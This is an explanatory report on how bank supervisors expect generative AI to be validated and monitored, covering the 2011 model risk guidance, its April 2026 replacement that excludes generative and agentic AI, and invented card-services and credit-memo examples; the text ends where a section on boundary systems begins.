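# How bank supervisors expect generative AI to be tested, documented and monitored

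## What is model risk, and where do banks use generative AI?

In banking, a model is a method that turns data into an output the bank relies on, such as how likely a borrower is to default, whether a card payment looks like fraud, or what a bond is worth. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Banks handle this risk through model risk management (MRM), in which they list, test, approve, monitor and retire their models. US supervisors published guidance on MRM in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or code. When it was published, many banks were already using large language models, which produce text, to answer customers and draft work for staff.

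### Supervisors, rules and guidance

A bank supervisor is a public body that oversees banks so that they stay solvent, obey the law and treat customers properly. Its inspectors, called examiners, read a bank's policies and records, interview managers, test samples of loans or transactions, and tell the bank what to fix. In the United States, three federal agencies share this work: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026), though most of the very largest banks hold national charters and so come under the OCC. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the large banks of the euro area, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common standards for the EU. In Britain, the Bank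 of England supervises banks' soundness and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises their conduct.

A rule is legally binding. A US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final text, after which it can penalise a bank for breaking the rule. Supervisory guidance is a supervisor's published view of sound practice, and a bank does not break the law by working differently. However, an examiner can still object to the danger posed by a badly tested model, and banks can learn from the guidance beforehand what examiners consider good testing.

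Much supervision happens without new rules or guidance. According to *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a 2026 Reuters story in The Daily Record, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners have begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. They also ask about vendors, client data and "kill switches" for shutting a system down. The story's sources are three unnamed people, who said the examiners were gathering information and not yet prescribing anything.

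### A scorecard that fails

A credit scorecard is one of the simplest models that can cause a lender serious losses. It gives applicants points for things like income, years in their current job and past missed payments, and the lender approves anyone whose total passes a cut-off. Suppose a lender builds a scorecard from the records of salaried customers who applied in branches, and expects 3% of those who pass to default. Two years later it opens an online channel and uses the same scorecard for applicants who mostly do freelance work. The scorecard still adds up the points correctly, but a year of good income is a weaker predictor of repayment for a freelancer, and 7% of the new borrowers default. On 10,000 loans, that is 700 defaults instead of the expected 300. If each default costs $3,000, the lender loses $1.2 million more than it priced for.

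The scorecard in this invented case was coded correctly, but the lender used it on a different group of people from the one it suited. If a programmer had treated a blank field as "no missed payments", the model itself would have been wrong, and the losses might have looked much the same. The lender could have caught either fault through outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with what happened or with correct answers. The comparison is slow here because borrowers take months to default, but it is simple because each borrower either defaults or doesn't.

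Banks commonly divide the work of preventing such failures among three groups, called the "lines of defence". The first includes the business owner, who wants the model and is responsible for its use, and the developers who build it. The second includes validators, who are independent of the developers and check that the model is sound and fit for its stated use. Supervisors want validation to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two groups followed the bank's policies.

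In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe how this division applies to language models. They work at Wells Fargo but write in their own name. The process starts with a use case, one defined task for which the bank uses a model. Several independent groups assess its risks, and the bank assigns a risk tier that determines how strictly it will control the model. Developers then choose a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) and test whether its answers are complete, relevant and correct. Before the bank approves the launch, validators run their own tests, compare the live version with the one the developers tested, and check for the required controls and a concrete monitoring plan.

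In practice, responsibility for AI is less orderly. Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, complained of "fragmented ownership" in a speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026). He said some banks split responsibility across IT, data science teams, business lines and control functions, and nobody clearly answers for the result. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) brought together supervisors and 13 banks, nine of which had placed AI risk entirely within their existing risk management function. Nobody had yet measured whether that arrangement works.

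### How a language model writes an answer

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It has learned from a very large body of text which tokens tend to follow which. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. T is the "temperature", which developers can often set.

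Suppose a customer asks for a late fee back, and the answer so far reads "The bank". The next word can only be "may", with a score of 3, "will", with 2, or "cannot", with 0. At a temperature of 1, the next word is "may" about 71% of the time and "will" about 26%. At 0.5, the shares are 88% and 12%. Even at the lower temperature, about one customer in eight sees "will", which reads as a promise, while most see "may". Because each new word depends on the words before it, the rest of the answer will tend to build on that promise.

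A temperature near zero makes the software choose the top-scoring word almost every time, but the same question can still get different answers. Customers may phrase it differently, or have said something earlier in the conversation that changes the model's input. Small rounding differences on the vendor's computers can change which word scores highest when the scores are close, and the vendor may have updated the model between answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list both the randomness and the freedom of phrasing among the difficulties for validators. A validator who reruns a scorecard on the same applicant should get the same score, but this basic check doesn't work for a language model without modification.

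The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A fluent but false statement is called a hallucination, and it can be subtle. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that generated text can get the trend right and the details badly wrong, especially when it involves financial figures. The general text used to train a model also probably does not include a particular bank's current fee schedule.

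The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up approved documents and the language model answers from them. The bank first splits its documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it too, finds the passages with the closest lists, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer only from them. When a fee changes, the bank can update a document without changing the model. Reviewers can also check an answer against the retrieved passages.

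They check groundedness, which means whether the retrieved documents support the answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if the search returns last year's fee schedule, or the page on business cards when the customer has a personal card. Even when the search returns the right passage, the model can misstate it.

Banks used chatbots long before generative AI. The older kind sorts a customer's message into one of a fixed list of topics and returns an answer that a member of staff wrote beforehand. It sometimes returns the wrong script, but the bank's compliance staff can read every answer before launch. They can't do this with a generative assistant, because it writes its answers when customers ask. A language model that only picks which script to send falls between the two. It has what Bhattacharyya and colleagues call a bounded output, and testing it is much closer to testing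 a scorecard.

### How many banks use it, and for what

Most European banks use AI of some kind. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share at 92% of EU banks, and Machado gave a figure of more than 85% for the large banks under European supervision. Those figures include fraud detection and credit scoring, so they are a poor guide to the use of language models. The EBA also reports that 55% of surveyed banks already used general-purpose AI or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes. General-purpose AI here largely means large language models, and agentic AI is generative AI that can take actions, such as moving money or changing a record, as well as answer questions. The EBA's *Special topic*, an undated analysis of artificial intelligence, reports that around 40% of EU banks use general-purpose AI, mostly in customer support and internal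 processes. The 55% and 40% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show growth.

British figures are more recent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, covered 196 firms, including insurers and investment firms as well as banks. DIGIT reported in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) that 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the respondents and scope changed between surveys. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems firms reported. Foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two categories don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

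Of the 105 firms that completed the longer version of the 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, a term that included tools that merely support a human decision. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT reported that about 16% used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including those that planned to in the coming year, and that no more than 9% used or expected to use them for tasks such as starting payments or approving customer outcomes. In the United States, the agencies were still collecting this sort of information in 2026. The OCC said in April that it, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC planned a formal request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

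In retail banking, much of the use of generative AI is in customer service. The EBA lists digital assistants (some voice-based), automated answers to common questions, guidance for online self-service, and tools that help call-centre staff during calls. Banks can also use a model to summarise transcripts of complaint calls and find out what is annoying customers, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe. It matters who sees the text first, because a call-centre worker can notice a bad suggestion and ignore it, whereas a customer chatting with an assistant has only its answer to rely on.

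Commercial banking, which serves businesses, involves a lot of work with documents, and banks use generative AI for some of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention chatbots that retrieve and summarise outside research for credit memos, which set out a bank's case for a loan. Machado adds contract review, the interpretation of regulations, and support for the staff who manage client relationships.

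None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI to score borrowers. They kept to established machine-learning methods, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. None used generative AI to detect fraud either, although the EBA lists fraud detection and notification among the common consumer-facing uses of general-purpose and agentic AI. The two findings may differ because they cover different banks and use broader or narrower categories, and the ECB warns against generalising from so small a sample.

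Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. For generative AI, Machado pointed to a small number of large providers whose models are not fully transparent to the banks that use them. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

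### The card-services assistant and the credit-memo tool

The rest of this report uses two invented systems as examples. The main one is a card-services assistant at an imaginary US bank. It handles 200,000 conversations a month about fees and disputed payments. The bank pays a vendor for access to the vendor's language model. The bank's own developers built the rest of the system: a RAG search over the bank's fee schedules, card agreements and dispute procedures; the standing instructions sent to the model with every question; and a way to hand conversations over to staff. The assistant cannot refund a fee or file a dispute, so it is generative but not agentic.

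A customer might ask whether it is too late to dispute a charge from seven weeks ago. The system retrieves a passage on deadlines, the model writes a reply, and the customer acts on it. The customer may drop a valid claim if the stated deadline is too short, or wait and lose the claim if it is too long. No employee reads the reply before it goes out. A fault in one conversation in a thousand would affect 200 conversations a month. The head of card services owns the use case and is accountable for it. The bank's validators have to assess the system, although they did not build the model at its center and cannot inspect its inner workings.

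The commercial counterpart, also invented, drafts credit memos on small businesses for a loan officer at the same bank. It reads an applicant's tax returns and financial statements and describes the business, the loan request and the ability to repay. The officer corrects and signs the draft before it goes to whoever approves the loan. Suppose the business has $180,000 a year in cash to cover $150,000 in loan payments, a ratio of 1.2. If the tool misreads the $180,000 as $210,000, the draft will show a ratio of 1.4, and a borrower with little to spare will look comfortable. The officer has the tax return but will catch the mistake only by checking the draft against it.

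## What did the 2011 guidance ask for, and where does a language model not fit it?

From 2011 to 2026, US examiners judged banks' models by the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance's replacement in April 2026. Banks had already built policies, test routines and validation teams around the 2011 text when language models arrived. Each bank then had to decide whether to put language models through the same routines, which fitted them badly in places.

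### What the agencies asked for

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A model has an input component that supplies data and assumptions, a processing component that calculates the estimates, and a reporting component that presents them to the business. In a credit scorecard, these are the application data, the points formula and the screen that shows a loan officer the result. Inputs could be judgments, such as an officer's rating of a company's managers from 1 to 5, as long as the output was quantitative.

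In a footnote, the agencies wrote that "more qualitative approaches", which did not meet the definition of a model, were outside the guidance but that banks should also apply "a rigorous control process" to them. The agencies did not describe that process, so banks could later argue over chatbots.

The guidance's three main parts covered development and use, validation, and governance. In the first, the agencies expected developers to document a model's purpose, show that their data suit the model, and test it on ordinary and extreme inputs to find where it fails. The agencies also valued criticism from the managers who use a model, but warned that users seldom question a result that favours them. For example, a sales manager is more likely to object to a scorecard that rejects good customers than to one that accepts bad ones.

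Under the second part, people with no stake in the result validate the model before the bank first uses it. They review it at least once a year and after any material change. Developers may run some of the tests if an independent person critically reviews their work. If validators find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits until someone fixes the faults. The agencies suggested judging validators' influence partly by whether their findings had led the bank to change its models.

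Governance covers the board's oversight, written policies, internal audit and records. A bank should keep an inventory that lists each model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, and the dates of its validations. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works and its limits. If the inventory had listed the failed scorecard from the previous section as "salaried applicants in branches only", someone might have stopped the lender from using the scorecard online.

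The agencies told banks to scale all this to their risks. A community bank with a few fairly simple models could do much less than a large bank with many complicated ones.

### A credit scorecard under the guidance

Validation had three elements: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard to predict whether a borrower will default within a year.

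A model is conceptually sound if its design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. To judge this, the validators read the developers' records, ask why each factor is in the scorecard, and check that the past borrowers in the data resemble the applicants the lender expects. They also do a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how much the output changes. One more missed payment should lower the score, while an extra $100 of annual income should hardly move it. If the $100 moves the score by 40 points, the developers may have chosen a poor cutoff between two income bands.

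Ongoing monitoring starts when the lender begins to use the scorecard. Staff check that the data still arrive complete and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the scores with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's scores for the same people. They also study overrides, cases where an employee rejects the model's answer. If loan officers often approve applicants below the cut-off and those borrowers repay, the scorecard probably needs revising.

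Outcomes analysis is often back-testing, in which validators compare a model's forecasts with results from a period that the developers did not use to build it. They might, for example, follow 10,000 loans for a year.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Expected range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 7% | 140 | 118–162 | 151 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 99–141 | 172 |
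| High | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28–52 | 37 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 267–333 | 360 |

If the predicted rate p is right for n borrowers who default independently, the number of defaults will fall within np ± 1.96√(np(1−p)) about 95% of the time. For the middle band, this range is 120 ± 21. Borrowers don't default quite independently, since many lose their jobs in the same recession, so a careful lender would allow a wider range, but 172 defaults would still be far outside it.

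The scorecard still puts the bands in the right order, with actual default rates of 7.6%, 4.3% and 0.9%. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, calls this ability to rank discriminatory power, and calls accuracy about the default rates themselves predictive power. A lender that only wants to pick the safest applicants needs discriminatory power. If it also sets interest rates from the predictions, it needs predictive power too, and with this scorecard it would be undercharging the middle band.

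The validators look for the cause and find that 64 of the 172 defaults came from 400 borrowers who had started a new job in the six months before they applied, a default rate of 16%. The other 3,600 borrowers in the band defaulted at 3%, as predicted. The developers therefore give fewer points to people in new jobs, and the lender tests the old and new scorecards side by side on later loans. If the new one does no better, it needs more work. Since a year is a long time to wait, the lender can also track early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments.

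### The same steps with a language model

Part of this work carries over easily to the card-services assistant. Validators can check that the fee schedules it searches are current, that nobody edits its standing instructions without approval, and that it hands conversations to staff when it should. The vendor's language model is much harder to validate.

The validators can't check whether the model's training data suit card customers, because the vendor has not disclosed the data. Disclosure would help less than it does with a scorecard, since developers train these models on so much text that Bhattacharyya and colleagues call testing its integrity virtually impossible. The validators also can't trace a wrong answer to one factor, the way they traced the extra defaults to new jobs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that explaining the overall behaviour of a text-to-text model still needs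 considerable research, and may need a new idea of what an explanation is.

In 2011, the agencies expected a bank that could not see a vendor's code to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Both are harder with text. Suppose the bank accepts disputes for 60 days after a charge. Changing "seven weeks" to "7 weeks" in a customer's message should not change the assistant's answer, but changing it to "nine weeks" should reverse the answer. Validators can expect a small change in income to cause a small change in a model's output, but they have to decide how each one-word edit to a message should affect the assistant's answer.

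To benchmark its model, the bank could ask another vendor's model the same questions. The two replies might both be right without sharing a sentence. They might also give the same wrong deadline because both vendors trained their models on web pages about other banks' rules. The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort, and that risk is greater with language models.

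Outcomes analysis is the part of the guidance that fits a language model least well. A lender's own records show when a borrower defaults, but a customer who drops a valid dispute after reading the wrong deadline may never learn of the error, let alone tell the bank. Someone has to read the conversation and grade it, and the grade then serves as the outcome. At two minutes each, grading all 200,000 conversations would take about 6,700 hours a month, the work of roughly 40 full-time employees. The bank can instead grade a sample, or use another language model as the grader, in which case it has to check that model as well.

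A question about the dispute deadline has one correct answer, but "Why did you charge me this fee?" has many acceptable answers, which differ in tone, length and whether they mention a refund. For systems like the assistant, Bhattacharyya and colleagues separately grade whether the search found the right passages, whether the answer is grounded in them, and whether it addresses the question. A reply can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the bank has to decide how much each matters.

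Repeating a test can also give a different result. In the earlier late-fee example, the answer contained a promise about 26% of the time. A validator who asks the question once has roughly a 74% chance of missing it. Asking five times reduces the chance to about 22%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend recording every setting that affects the choice of words, including those of the random number generator. If validators still can't reproduce an answer exactly, they should measure how much its meaning varies.

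A test result may also go out of date without the bank changing anything. The agencies wanted banks to validate material changes before using them, which works when the bank's own developers make the changes. If the vendor updates its model in June, a validation report from March no longer describes the system customers are using.

The bank might use the same vendor model in both the card-services assistant and the tool that drafts credit memos, and its inventory has to cover both uses. The 2011 guidance asked banks to list a variation of a model separately if it needed its own validation, and to cross-reference it with the other variations, so the bank would have two entries. The cross-reference matters because a weakness in reading numbers could cause wrong fees in one system and wrong cash figures in the other. The agencies had asked banks to consider such shared weaknesses when they added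 up their model risk.

A loan officer who corrects a draft from the credit-memo tool is overriding it, so the bank can still count and study overrides. The count will miss errors that the officer did not notice. It may also be skewed, for the reason the agencies gave about users: an officer who wants the loan approved has less reason to question a favorable repayment ratio than a poor one. The assistant produces no overrides unless a conversation reaches staff.

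### Was a chatbot a model at all?

A bank that classified its chatbot as a model was expected to validate it before launch. If the bank could show that the chatbot was not a model, only the footnote about a "rigorous control process" applied. In a letter to the White House's science and technology office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, accepted that language models rely on numerical methods to predict words but said it was unclear whether the resulting text is a "quantitative estimate".

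It would be a strained reading to treat the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word as the estimates, and the finished text as only a report of them. The bank relies on the scorecard's estimate because it wants to know how likely a borrower is to default. With a language model, it cares whether the finished sentence is true, not how likely the word "will" is to follow "The bank".

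An older chatbot that sends prewritten replies may calculate a probability for each topic a message could be about. Taken literally, the definition then fits that chatbot better than it fits the card-services assistant, even though the chatbot is much easier to check. The definition sorts systems by the form of their output, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

In its 2021 handbook, the OCC listed chatbots among banks' uses of AI and wrote that some AI may meet the definition of a model, although AI outputs are not always quantitative. It said banks should match their risk management to "the level of risk of the function that the AI supports", regardless of how they classified the AI. By that standard, the card-services assistant needs strong controls because customers act on its replies, while a system that suggests subject lines for internal emails needs few.

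The handbook also described simple quantitative tools that follow fixed rules, such as a spreadsheet that adds up columns, which banks could control much more lightly than models. A language model doesn't belong with these tools either, because nobody can work out its answers by reading its rules. The OCC wrote its advice for its own examiners and did not settle who inside the bank should check a system that fits neither group.

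A bank's label for a system could determine whether independent validators reviewed it at all. Most banks classed Microsoft Copilot, an assistant for office staff, as a productivity tool and did not validate it, according to Risk.net's commentary *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026). Risk.net canvassed 13 banks for Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* (2026). Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to the summary on Risk.net's *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk. This is close to what the OCC had advised, but it works only if someone other than the system's owner judges the risk.

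Banks also disagreed about who should oversee AI. Some gave it to their model risk specialists, while others treated it as an enterprise-wide risk for senior leaders to oversee, according to WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management*. One argument for the second approach is that validators trained on scorecards may not be the best people to assess cybersecurity and copyright, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues count among the "non-model" risks of generative AI. For example, an attacker might trick the card-services assistant into revealing customer data, or the vendor might have trained its model on copyrighted documents.

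### Extending the guidance or dropping it

Before ChatGPT was released, the Bank Policy Institute (2021), which lobbies for the largest banks, told regulators that the guidance was "flexible enough to cover risks related to AI". Its letter dealt largely with uses such as fraud detection and credit underwriting, in which models mostly produce scores. The institute also expected people to make nearly all the final decisions. The card-services assistant, however, produces text, and no employee approves its replies.

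Bhattacharyya and colleagues apply the same idea to generative AI, keeping the three elements of validation and adding new tests to each, such as tests for false statements and offensive language. In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, Sharma (2026), a model risk leader at Citi, also argued for keeping the framework, shortly before the agencies replaced it. Sharma thought the definition of a model might be too narrow for AI agents but considered independent validation and effective challenge still sound. Sharma's main worry about validation was that a system might adapt between reviews, changing its behaviour materially without anyone formally redeveloping it.

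Much of the guidance does apply to the card-services assistant. Validators could read in a statement of purpose that the assistant answers questions about fees and disputes and should not give mortgage advice. Questions about fees and deadlines have correct answers, so reviewers can count errors. The agencies also let a bank use a model it could not fully test beforehand, as long as it told managers about the gap and added other controls. Sharma's worry applies only in part, because the assistant does not learn from its customers. It changes when bank staff edit the documents, which the bank can control, or when the vendor updates the model, which the bank may not be able to control.

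The 2011 guidance fits a language model least well on conceptual soundness. A validator can explain why missed payments should predict default, and would doubt a scorecard that raised applicants' scores for missing payments, even if it had passed its tests. Nobody can explain in the same way why a language model will state a particular bank's deadline correctly. There are good reasons to make the model answer from approved documents, but it can still misstate what they say. The bank therefore has to rely much more on test results than it would with a scorecard, even though those results are harder to get.

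By 2025 the Bank Policy Institute had changed its mind and called the guidance ill-suited to AI that can give different outputs for the same input. It also blamed the guidance for delays of up to nine months in approving new or updated tools, the payments news site PYMNTS reported that October. The institute argued that the guidance dated from a time of deterministic models for calculating capital and liquidity. That description is too narrow, because the guidance lists credit underwriting first among the uses of models and accepts that every model has some uncertainty. A scorecard's forecasts are uncertain even though it gives the same applicant the same score each time. A language model's answer to the same input can also vary, which makes simple reruns and back-tests less reliable, but the model still needs a stated purpose and an independent reviewer.

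The complaint about delay is stronger. A lender may use a scorecard for five years, and the bad one in the earlier example cost $1.2 million on 10,000 loans, so a nine-month check could easily be worth the wait. But if a language model's vendor releases a new version every six months, the version that validators tested will be out of date before a nine-month approval ends. Waiting also leaves the work with call-centre staff, who get deadlines wrong too, and as the Bank Policy Institute pointed out in 2021, regulators should compare AI with whatever it replaces. However, "up to nine months" is a maximum from a lobby group, and is weak evidence of the usual delay.

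The Consumer Bankers Association called the guidance the right foundation but said its demands for documentation, testing and validation slowed even low-risk AI, while non-bank competitors faced less scrutiny. The agencies had told banks to scale the work to the risk, but the association found individual sections of the guidance too prescriptive to allow this. Its argument is convincing for a system that suggests email subject lines, but much less so for the card-services assistant, whose mistakes reach customers directly.

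The association also complained that banks, especially smaller ones, struggle to get even part of the expected information from large AI vendors. A lender unhappy with a vendor's scorecard could build its own, but few banks could build a leading language model. The association wanted examiners to accept limits to what a bank can find out, and to use their powers over vendors more often when those vendors refuse to share what banks need.

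The institute called for outright repeal in April 2025, but senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed and wanted consistent supervision and audit of models, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the institute represents banks that would save money and the executives run the work that repeal would threaten.

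An unnamed head of AI at a large global bank went further in Risk.net's commentary *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model." In the same commentary, Sharma agreed that validation in the traditional sense is difficult, but still wanted banks to validate generative AI systems before deploying them, to expose their weaknesses. Sharma's argument is stronger for the card-services assistant. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product, and the assistant has one use, which validators can test against the bank's own documents.

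Copilot is harder to validate because an employee may use it for tasks as different as shortening an email and summarising a loan file. The bank can validate the loan file summaries if it knows about them, but it can't test every task that thousands of employees might think of. It has to restrict what they may do with the tool or depend on them to check the results.

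## Why did US regulators leave generative AI out of the 2026 guidance?

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC, joined by the FDIC, replaced the 2011 guidance and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. They explained in a footnote that the technology is new and changing fast. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a second reason two weeks later, saying in a speech that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance in ways nobody had intended (Federal Reserve, 2026).

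### What the agencies replaced

Each agency issued the guidance under its own number and withdrew its older documents. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

| Agency | New document | Documents withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | SR 26-2 | SR 11-7 (the 2011 guidance); SR 21-8 (a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering) |
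| OCC | Bulletin 2026-13 | Bulletin 2011-12 (the 2011 guidance); Bulletin 2021-19 (the 2021 statement); Bulletin 1997-24 (credit scoring); the handbook for examiners on model risk |
| FDIC | FIL-15-2026 | FIL-22-2017 (its adoption of the 2011 guidance); FIL-27-2021 (the 2021 statement) |

The loss of the handbook matters for chatbots because the OCC had advised in it that the controls on an AI system should match the risk of the system's function, whether or not the system counted as a model.

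The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. It is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance and produces quantitative estimates from data. The agencies added the word "complex" and removed mathematical theories from the list. Simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that divides a company's cash by its loan payments, is not a model, and neither is software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A credit scorecard probably still counts because, although it only adds up points, its developers chose the points by studying past defaults. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets the new definition as an attempt to bring fewer systems under the guidance.

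The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies on many complicated models or does unusual business for its size. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the figure appears to match the OCC's upper limit for community banks. The OCC had already tried to reassure community banks in Bulletin 2025-26, which said the OCC's guidance did not require them to validate models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes that bulletin as correcting earlier misinterpretations.

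Larger banks no longer face a yearly model review. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and what data the bank has. Much of this depends on the model's "materiality", which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the bank's decisions. A scorecard used to decide $2 billion of card lending is highly material and needs rigorous checks. A bank might only need to list a model that forecasts demand for paper statements and watch for signs that it is becoming more important.

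The agencies still generally expect banks to validate a model before using it. A bank with an urgent need can use the model first, provided it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as closer monitoring. The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge, but they now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the validators' position in the organisation.

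The regulators also relaxed the assessment of conceptual soundness, the part of validation least suited to language models. Where examining a model's theory is less practical, validators can now compare the model with others or use measures of how interpretable it is. This would have helped the validators of the card-services assistant if the guidance covered generative AI, because they can't explain from theory why the vendor's model should state a deadline correctly.

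For vendor models, the agencies acknowledge that a bank may never see the code, data or method. They still want the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, to monitor the results, and to justify any changes it makes to suit its own business. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the agencies no longer explicitly ask for a contingency plan in case the vendor fails or withdraws the product. This omission could hurt a bank whose customer service depends on one vendor.

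### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's letter repeats the sentence with "alone" after "guidance", which makes the limit of the promise clearer. In another footnote, the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

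Suppose a lender validates its scorecard every three years, less often than other banks. An examiner should not criticise it for the interval alone. But if the lender records 172 defaults in a band where it expected 120, and keeps lending at the old price, the examiner can object to the lending itself. The examiner has to identify a danger or a broken law, not just a missing report.

This changes practice more than law, since the 2011 text was not binding either. The law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners long treated it as though it had the force of law. The US Government Accountability Office concluded that the 2011 text was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

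How much protection remains depends on what counts as unsafe. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* list a final rule of 27 August on unsafe or unsound practices and "matters requiring attention", the notices in which examiners tell a bank to correct something. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, saying the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. If that warning is right, the protection is weaker than the footnote suggests.

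### The exclusion and the reasons for it

The agencies said they left generative AI and agentic AI models out of the guidance because the models are "novel and rapidly evolving." They did not define "generative AI" or "agentic AI."

In the next sentence, the agencies say that a bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide" its choice of controls for anything the guidance leaves out. For the card-services assistant, these practices would include the bank's procedures for approving new products, choosing vendors, protecting data, handling complaints and complying with consumer law. Nothing in the guidance prevents the bank from also continuing to send the assistant to its model validators. In 2011 the agencies asked for "a rigorous control process" for approaches that were not models. They now ask only for "appropriate governance and controls", and the bank has to work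 out what is appropriate.

The stated reason is partly convincing. Methods for testing language models were still changing. In a spring 2026 report, the OCC listed "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the risks of advanced AI (quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). The old guidance lasted 15 years, but if the agencies had prescribed a particular test for false statements in April, it might have been obsolete by the end of the year.

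However, the new guidance prescribes no specific tests for any model. Its principles are that a model should have a clear purpose, testing that matches its risk, known limits, and monitoring. These would not go out of date when a vendor releases a better model. Rapid change is a good reason to leave out technical detail, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from such general principles.

Bowman's reason explains the exclusion better. If examiners had been applying a text about quantitative estimates to systems that write prose, an outright exclusion would stop them, whereas another flexible principle might not have. In remarks published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman said the guidance "now applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications" and that new technologies may need a different approach. The exclusion also addresses bank lobbyists' complaint that the old routine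 delayed new tools for months. The OCC (2026) presented the guidance as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden".

Delay can be dangerous. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), another opinion article, gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software. Criminals with similar tools can attack while a bank is still validating its defences, so a bank that spends months on validation may be less safe than one that starts using the defences at once. The argument is strong for security tools but much weaker for the card-services assistant, because customers can phone the bank while validators test the assistant.

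### Three systems near the boundary

The agencies kept "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" within the guidance, so it covers an AI system only if the system is neither generative nor agentic and meets the definition of a model. The OCC (2026) confirmed this division in its November framework for examiners, but the division is hard to apply to some common systems.

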